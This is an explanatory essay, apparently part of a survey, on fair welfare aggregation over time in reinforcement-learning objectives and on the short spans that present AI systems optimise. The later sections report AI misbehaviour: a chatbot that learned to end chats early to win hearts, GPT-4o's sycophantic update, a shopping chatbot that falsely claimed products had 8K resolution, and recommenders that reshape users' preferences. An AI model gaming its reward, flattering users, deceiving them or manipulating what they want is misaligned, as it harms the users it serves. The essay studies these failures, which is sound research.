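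State augmentation solves this problem by adding each person's total so far to the state. The agent doesn't need to know the order in which benefits or losses arrived. The reward can be zero until the last step and then equal the score for the final totals, or the agent can receive the change in the score at every step. Suppose the objective is L, and Ines has a total of 16 while Tom has 4. Five more units of welfare earn a reward of √21 − √16 ≈ 0.58 if they go to Ines, and √9 − √4 = 1 if they go to Tom. Starting from totals of zero, the step-by-step rewards add up to L at the end of the run. With a discount factor below 1 they don't, because early increases count for more than late ones.

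| Criterion | Can a Markov reward express it? | What the agent has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stage | No | The step number |
| Actual stage | Yes | The step number |
| Expected total | No | The step number |
| Actual total | Only with running totals in the state | The step number and each person's total |

With running totals, a designer can also reward fairness before the final outcome. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways to send 40,000 vaccine doses to each of two countries over four months. In one plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. The final totals are equal, but the second plan seems fairer because early doses can prevent illness. Suppose we score each plan by finding the running total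 of the country with fewer doses at the end of each month, then adding up the four results. The first plan scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000, and the second scores 10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 = 100,000. This differs from a per-timestep order because each monthly comparison uses all the doses the countries have received so far.

### What memory costs

There are far fewer possible running totals than complete histories. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent gives 24 doughnuts to three children, one at a time. There are about 282 billion sequences in which it can do this, but only 2,925 combinations of totals can occur over the whole process.

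Even so, the number of combinations grows quickly. If each person can gain 0 or 1 at each step, a person's total after T steps has T + 1 possible values, and a table for n people needs (T + 1)ⁿ entries. For ten people, that is about 10²⁰ entries after 100 steps and 10⁴⁰ after 10,000, though scarcity makes many of these combinations impossible. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each combination, but it has to handle totals that keep growing during the run.

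Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting the memory fade. If Zₜ is a person's remembered welfare and uₜ is what the person gains at step t, then

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where γₚ is a discount factor for the past. A factor of 1 gives the exact total and a factor of 0 keeps only the current step. With any factor below 1, the remembered amount never exceeds the largest possible gain divided by 1 − γₚ, however long the run lasts. Recording each person's average instead of a total would also keep the numbers small, but the agent would then have to know how many steps have passed in order to update the average, and that number grows without limit.

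Kumar and Yeoh tested this with an agent that distributed two indivisible resources among ten people at each step, choosing one of the 45 possible pairs of recipients. A recipient's gain varied randomly between 0 and 1, but for two advantaged people it was always between 0.8 and 1. An agent that only maximised the total would therefore keep favouring those two. The agent's reward gave a weight of 0.1 to the recipients' immediate gain and 0.9 to the change in a welfare function of everyone's remembered welfare. This function was either the remembered welfare of the worst-off person or Nash welfare, here the product of everyone's remembered welfare.

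The agents trained for a million steps, in runs that lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh repeated each configuration ten times. The main results were:

| Memory | Result |
|---|---|
| None (γₚ = 0) | High inequality at every run length |
| Exact totals (γₚ = 1) | Fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but no fairer than having no memory at 10,000 |
| Fading (γₚ = 0.99) | Learned fair policies at all run lengths, with both welfare functions |

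A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare but not for helping the worst-off person. The reward for helping the worst-off person changes less often, so the agent needs a longer memory to learn from it. With a factor of 0.999, the agent performed about as well as the one with exact totals in runs of up to 1,000 steps, and better in longer runs.

The failure of exact totals is good evidence that they make learning harder, but not that they make it impossible. A million training steps contain only 100 complete runs of 10,000 steps. Each run also had a fixed length, so the designer could have kept the inputs within bounds by dividing every total by that length. Alamdari and colleagues use another way to make exact memory easier to learn with. Their algorithm, FairQCM, generates extra training examples by combining an experience with different records of the past. It learned fair policies from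 less experience than methods that use the entire history or a neural memory module.

Fading memory also changes the objective. With a factor of 0.99, a benefit loses half its weight after about 69 steps. If each step is a day, a benefit received a year ago has less than 3% of its original weight, so a deprived childhood would hardly count. A half-life of 40 years would require a factor of about 0.99995, which is much closer to 1 than any factor below 1 that Kumar and Yeoh tested. A person's remembered welfare would still have a limit, but a large one of roughly 21,000 times the largest daily gain.

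Another case from their paper shows that running totals can cause problems even when past benefits don't fade. Alice is the only recipient for ten steps, and then Bob joins. An agent that tries to equalise their totals may give Bob everything until he catches up, which Kumar and Yeoh think could be unfair to Alice. A whole-life view compares completed lives, so it wouldn't require this if Bob will keep receiving benefits for ten steps after Alice leaves. The designer therefore has to give the agent a reason to consider how long each person will be there, as well as what each has received so far.

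### Does the agent keep to its plan?

An agent that maximises the actual-total criterion with exact totals in its state has no reason to abandon its plan, because at every step it evaluates the future together with what people have already received. Without those totals, it may abandon its plan, as the planner who ignored the past did in the turn-taking example. In the task example, once agent 1 has done the first task, a controller that minimises the largest remaining cost will split the second. Agent 1 ends up with a total cost of 18 and agent 2 with 8, instead of 10 each.

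Many control systems repeatedly make a plan for the next several steps, carry out the first step and then plan again. *Welfarist Control Design* simulates this for households that share a power grid, using each household's total cost over the planning period. When the objective was to minimise the largest of these totals, one household received no grid energy in the first few steps of the plan and got compensation later. If each new plan again puts off the compensation, the household may never get any energy. When the paper simulated a loss of line capacity, individual plans with this objective spread the burden over all the households. But after repeated planning, the worst-affected household was worse off than with an objective that added up the costs, and the total cost was 13% higher.

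An agent that remembers the past can keep to a fair plan, but doing so may require it to leave someone with nothing. In *Time-consistent fair social choice*, Miyagishima (2023) describes two people of the same age. Al was rich and spent everything, while Bill was poor and saved for the future. Miyagishima asks whether to transfer 2 units per period from Bill to Al, starting in period 1.

| Outcome | Person | Period 0 | Every later period |
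|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Al | 20 | 0 |
| | Bill | 0 | 10 |
| Transfer | Al | 20 | 2 |
| | Bill | 0 | 8 |
| Steady version of no transfer | Al | 10 | 10 |
| | Bill | 5 | 5 |
| Steady version of transfer | Al | 11 | 11 |
| | Bill | 4 | 4 |

Suppose both people's welfare equals their consumption, and each discounts the future by a factor of 1/2 per period. From the standpoint of period 0, an income of c in every later period is worth c in total. Without the transfer, Al's life is worth 20 + 0 = 20, the same as a steady 10 in every period (10 + 10 = 20). The same calculation shows that Al and Bill are both indifferent between each outcome and its steady version.

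Miyagishima proves that Pareto indifference, which Pitis also assumes, conflicts with two other principles. Time consistency requires an evaluator to rank two outcomes in the same way before and after a period in which they don't differ. Help for the worst-off favours a transfer to whoever will have the least from now on, regardless of the past, when everyone's future consumption is constant. The argument goes as follows:

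1. In period 1, Al will have nothing for the rest of his life and Bill will have 10 in each period. Help for the worst-off therefore favours the transfer.
2. By time consistency, the transfer was already better in period 0.
3. By Pareto indifference, each outcome is exactly as good as its steady version, so the steady version of the transfer must be better than the steady version without it.
4. But in the steady versions, Bill is worse off from the start, and the transfer lowers his consumption from 5 to 4. Help for the worst-off therefore requires the opposite ranking.

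In the formal theorem, help for the worst-off applies only to someone who would otherwise have nothing, so the proof uses different numbers. The conflict arises even if everyone has the same preferences.

Each agent design gives up one of the three principles. The table shows how three designs that focus on the worst-off person evaluate the transfer. The stage-by-stage agent adds up the lowest consumption in each period, discounted by 1/2. The other two compare people by the steady level of consumption that would be as good for them as the consumption they get, one over the whole life and the other over what remains of it.

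| Design | Judgement in period 0 | Judgement in period 1 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage by stage | Transfer is better | Transfer is better | Pareto indifference |
| Whole lives, with memory of the past | Transfer is worse | Transfer is worse | Help for the worst-off regardless of the past |
| Remaining lives, without memory | Transfer is worse | Transfer is better | Time consistency |

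The stage-by-stage agent gives the outcome without a transfer a score of 0, because in every period someone has nothing. It gives the steady version of that outcome a score of 5 + 5 = 10, although Al and Bill are both indifferent between the two outcomes. The agent that considers only remaining lives plans in period 0 not to make the transfer, but later makes it.

Miyagishima recommends the whole-life design, which follows from the Pareto principle, time consistency, a continuity condition and a different principle of equity. This equity principle favours reducing inequalities that would otherwise last from the first period onwards. People's past choices cannot make them responsible for such inequalities. In the example, without the transfer, Al's life is as good as a steady 10 and Bill's is as good as a steady 5, so Bill is worse off and keeps his savings.

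This verdict is harsh on Al, who will have nothing for the rest of his life. Miyagishima defends it by arguing that people should bear some responsibility for their past choices. But running totals don't show whether someone's early welfare came from choice or luck. An agent that remembered only totals would treat Al the same as someone who had a happy childhood and then lost everything through illness. To treat them differently, it would need a record of why their circumstances changed.

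The designer must also be able to compare people's situations after different pasts. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that this is difficult if we start with a separate set of preferences for each history, because each set ranks only the plans that follow its own history. The paper therefore starts with preferences that cover all histories at a given time, and derives the preferences for each history from them.

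Kumar and Yeoh's fading memory is a further compromise, and it can conflict with the Pareto principle. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, the fairness part of its reward adds up over the run to the welfare function of what it remembers at the end. If memory fades by a factor of 0.9 per step, ten units of welfare received 30 steps before the end count as only 0.42, less than one unit received at the last step. Based on that part of the reward alone, the agent would give someone one unit late instead of ten units early, even if the person would much rather have the ten.

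## Whose welfare, and over what span, do present AI systems optimise?

Developers rarely give an AI system a measure of anyone's welfare to maximise. They use substitutes that are easier to record, such as ratings, clicks or passed tests. Each covers a limited span, such as one reply, one conversation, one task or a few weeks of use. A whole-life objective needs a far longer span and a way to identify which moments belong to the same person.

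### Single replies

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's replies, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to write replies with high predicted ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version, in which OpenAI scores the language model's responses on signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them.

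These scores usually apply to a single reply. A reward model may take the earlier conversation as input, but later effects on the user change the score only if the rater foresees them. Effects on people other than the user count mainly in the safety score.

The ratings often come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models at Meta on users' own reactions instead. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, then gave its predictions different weights in training three versions of a language model. Helpfulness and safety had the same weights in each version. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts:

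| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users often leave a heart when they finish a chat, so the model had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. A rate per reply also doesn't penalise a conversation that ends too soon. If a user has ten questions and leaves one heart at the end, a model that answers all ten gets 0.1 hearts per reply. If it says goodbye after two replies and still gets the heart, its rate is 0.5. Average momentary welfare has the same weakness, because it can rise when someone dies early.

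Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict continued use. Users whose share of first-day replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation across users, so it doesn't show that training a model to attract hearts makes people stay. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as continued use, can be much harder to model.

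### Whole conversations

Even within one conversation, choosing the best reply at each turn may not give the best result. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants help with an article. A model may write a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together. The value of each reply then depends on the others, so scoring replies separately and adding up the scores gives the wrong total.

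Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by the conversation it leads to:

Score of a reply = expected value of R(conversation so far, the reply, the turns that follow)

A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The conversation score, R, adds a score for completing the task to a rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. In one case, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One possible reply gives code based on guesses about what the user wants, and another asks the user what they want. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code, but the question gets the higher conversation score because it leads to code that works.

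To isolate the effect of looking ahead, Wu and colleagues compared models trained on immediate rewards with models trained on conversation scores. In a document-editing task, training on conversation scores led to documents closer to the target, fewer words to read and more interaction. Training on immediate rewards produced worse results even when those rewards contained the same components as the conversation scores.

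Their best-known results compare the trained model with an untrained one, so they reflect the training as a whole, not only its longer span. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear ones directly, down from 90%.

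Other researchers also score conversations as a whole. In a simulation in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), a language model playing the user rates each turn and then the full five-turn conversation. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) derives rewards for individual turns from a reward for the outcome. But according to *MUSIC* (2025), standard datasets mostly compare conversations that differ in the final turn, so it is hard for a reward model to learn what makes a whole conversation good.

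### Long tasks

Agents that write software already learn from rewards with a longer span. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) give an agent one reward at the end of a coding task, based on whether the result is correct. The discount factor is 1, so a success counts equally however long it takes. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model, used this method to train it. *RECAP* (2026) describes a similar reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, as typical of recent work.

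A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once. The agent then summarises its work and continues from the summary and the last few steps. This is a form of state augmentation in which the agent chooses what to remember. When Li and colleagues kept the same agent but changed the model that wrote its summaries, the success rate varied from 49.0% to 55.5%.

These rewards depend on a whole sequence of actions, as a whole-life objective would, but the sequence covers a task rather than anyone's life. An agent that finishes a program still gets the full reward even if the program harms its users a year later.

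### Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many researchers treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one that user finds most rewarding. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning adds up engagement, such as clicks, over several steps.

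How many visits ahead a system looks can change what it recommends. Suppose ordinary recommendations earn 2 units of engagement per visit. Clickbait earns 3 on the first visit, but the user then loses trust and every later visit earns 1. A system that looks only one visit ahead chooses clickbait, but one that looks three visits ahead chooses ordinary recommendations, because they earn 6 in total and clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

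But a longer horizon also gives the system more time to gain reward by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which a person can change once, permanently. If the changed person gives higher rewards on average than the original person ever could, a system with a long enough horizon will bring about the change.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

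The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user response. It later called this the wrong decision.

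OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concluded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The later account added that problems with a model's behaviour should be able to block a release even when the numbers look good. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) described how the company judges success. It wants people to leave having done what they came for, and it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, but does not aim to maximise the time they spend.

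Return visits cover a longer span than a thumbs-up, but they are an ambiguous sign of welfare. A person may come back because ChatGPT is useful or because they have become dependent on it, and someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to return. The case doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up signal did by itself, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### Approval is not welfare

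An objective can go wrong by combining moments badly or by measuring approval instead of welfare. Measuring over a longer span does not fix the second problem. If a user enjoys daily flattery for ten years, their ratings will stay high throughout, even if the flattery leads to repeated bad decisions.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between approval and benefit. Chatbots advised shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. In both cases a language model stood in for the human evaluators.

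They then tested both chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | Benefit | Regretted the purchase |
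|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular at first, but people who used the one trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a chatbot trained this way falsely said that two products had 8K resolution. Hindsight ratings remove the incentive for such claims because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product.

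Ratings made in hindsight still don't settle how to combine welfare from different moments. Even a complete utilitarian, who would add it up, would object to scoring single replies, because such scores leave out most later moments.

### Which of a person's evaluations counts?

Liang and colleagues could check each purchase against a fixed requirement. Over a longer period, people's standards change, and an AI system may cause the change. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model in which a person's evaluation of an event depends on their current preferences, beliefs and emotions.

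In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100 per step, but being shown them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him either way. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores:

- −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if Bob's current evaluation counts at each step
- 3 × 100 = 300 if his final evaluation counts for all the steps
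- 3 × −100 = −300 if his initial evaluation counts for all the steps

A system that follows either of the first two rules will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The third rule prevents this, but it can fail in other cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial evaluation will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules:

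| Evaluation that counts | What the rule can reward |
|---|---|
| The person's current one at each step | Making people easier to please |
| The final one, for every step | Manipulating people into approving of what happened |
| The initial one, for every step | Holding people to old wishes, or pushing them into lives they will hate |
| The ones they would have had without the system | Following those wishes even when this harms the person, with no aim of improving them |
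| The current one, but the system must not alter how the person changes | Doing little or nothing |
| The current one, for the next step only | Clickbait |
| One that the designer considers correct | Whatever the designer's choice implies, including changes in the person |
| All of them, where each must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often, doing nothing |

The first rule scores each moment separately, while the second and third score the whole period from one point of view. Looking at a whole life therefore doesn't solve the problem. The rule that uses the final evaluation gives a system the most freedom to manipulate the person, since it leaves out everything they thought earlier. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models resembles this rule, because raters judge a reply after it may have influenced them.

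State augmentation doesn't help either. An agent that records Bob's changing preferences can predict how he will evaluate each action, but the designer still has to decide which evaluation matters. The designer can't decide this from the numbers alone, because the same figures could describe a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to love mathematics, a change most people would welcome.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either encourage undesirable influence or make a system too cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems instead aim to meet a standard for good assistants, agreed by the people affected. Such a standard could forbid manipulation directly, though people would still have to agree on what counts as manipulation.

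### Every agent at every time step

Most of these objectives start with a known set of people, but Oesterheld (2018) tries to do without one in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. The proposal uses cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells that change state at each step according to a fixed rule. Any pattern in a finite group of cells counts as a structure, and every structure is a possible agent.

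To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld asks how well each possible goal would explain it. A goal is a function u that gives a value to the entire history h of the world. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a goal, given that structure s exists at time i, is

P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) × P(u) / P(s at i)

The term P(s at i | u) is the probability that someone pursuing u would have chosen this structure, and P(u) is higher for simpler goals. The value of the history is then

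V(h) = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s at i) u(h)

The sums run over all time steps, all structures that exist at each step and all possible goals. An object like a stone should get a high probability only for goals under which all histories are equally good, so it shouldn't affect the ranking.

The formula does not link a structure at one step to the same agent at the next, so an agent that persists for 80 steps enters the sum 80 times. Suppose one agent exists for 80 steps and values saving a forest at +1 throughout, while another exists for 30 steps and values it at −2. The formula gives 80 − 60 = +20 in favour of saving the forest, but counting each agent once gives 1 − 2 = −1.

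Long lives gain even more weight if agents care about their own welfare. Each term measures how much an agent values the whole history, so an agent with welfare 1 in each of four steps may value it at 4. The formula counts this value once for each step, for a total of 16. Two agents who each live for two steps at the same welfare contribute 2 × 2 = 4 apiece, for a total of 8. Complete utilitarianism would give 4 in both cases. The formula squares the length of a life, like one of the longevity bonuses that Broome rejected, so it also magnifies the badness of a long life of suffering.

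The formula adds up terms for each time step, but it is not a per-timestep order, because no step's value depends on that step alone. Oesterheld compares it with John Harsanyi's formula, which has one term for each agent. If goals never change, the two formulas give the same ranking when all agents exist for the same number of steps, but generally not otherwise.

The formula also implies an answer to Carroll and colleagues' question, because it applies each of a person's successive evaluations to the whole history. If Bob is shown conspiracy theories, he holds his original evaluation for one of the three steps and the conspiracy theorist's for the other two. The total is −300 + 300 + 300 = 300, so showing him the theories is the better choice under the formula.

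Oesterheld notes that nobody can compute the formula, even for a simple model world, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result. Dividing each agent's terms by the number of steps it exists would remove the extra weight on long lives, but this requires a rule for deciding which structures are the same agent.

### What a record of each person requires

A company might use accounts to decide which moments belong to one person. This can distort any objective that gives priority to people with worse lives. Suppose two people with lifetime welfare of 4 each share an account, so the agent records one person with 8. If the objective adds up the square roots of lifetime welfare, another unit for that account counts as √9 − √8 ≈ 0.17, when a unit for either person should count as √5 − √4 ≈ 0.24. Someone with two accounts would get too much priority, because each account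 records only part of their welfare. People who never use the system but are affected by it have no account.

The agent also needs data on each person over time. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) studies assistants that write a reflection after each session and use what they have learned about a user's preferences in later ones. This memory is the start of a personal record, but it covers what someone likes, not how well their life is going. Better memory also doesn't guarantee better treatment. OpenAI found that memory of the user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happens in general.

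A record of lifetime welfare would be very intrusive, because it might have to cover decades of someone's health, income, relationships and moods. Even for short writing sessions, Wu and colleagues asked participants not to include personal information and then scanned the conversations for it. Removing names offers limited protection, because the agent must still recognise the same person across sessions, and a long enough history can reveal who someone is.

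A designer can reduce the risk by storing less. An agent that needs only running totals can delete the details, but the person could then no longer check how the agent calculated them. An objective that also separates choice from bad luck would need the details, which would leave the person with less privacy.

### When the beneficiaries are AI systems

Oesterheld's proposal depends only on how well a goal explains something, not on whether it is alive or conscious, so it would count AI systems without any special provision. This avoids drawing a sharp line between what counts and what doesn't, but anyone who thinks welfare requires consciousness will reject the proposal. It would also give a program running at half speed twice the weight it would have at full speed, because the program needs twice as many steps to do the same things.

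A per-person order depends on what counts as one AI system. Suppose a language model holds 1,000 separate conversations, each containing one unit of welfare for the model. The plain total is 1,000 however we count individuals. The square-root score is about 32 if the model is a single individual with a lifetime welfare of 1,000, but 1,000 if each conversation is a separate individual. A neutral level for adding a life would apply once in the first case and 1,000 times in the second.

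The boundaries in time are also unclear. Li and colleagues' agents lose direct access to the earlier parts of a task and continue from a summary and, usually, the last two exchanges. One could regard each agent as a single individual with a poor memory or as a series of short-lived ones. Developers also routinely copy, pause and restart software, whereas dividing a person's brain between two bodies is a thought experiment. Anyone designing a whole-life objective that included AI systems would therefore have to settle from the start what counts as one life.
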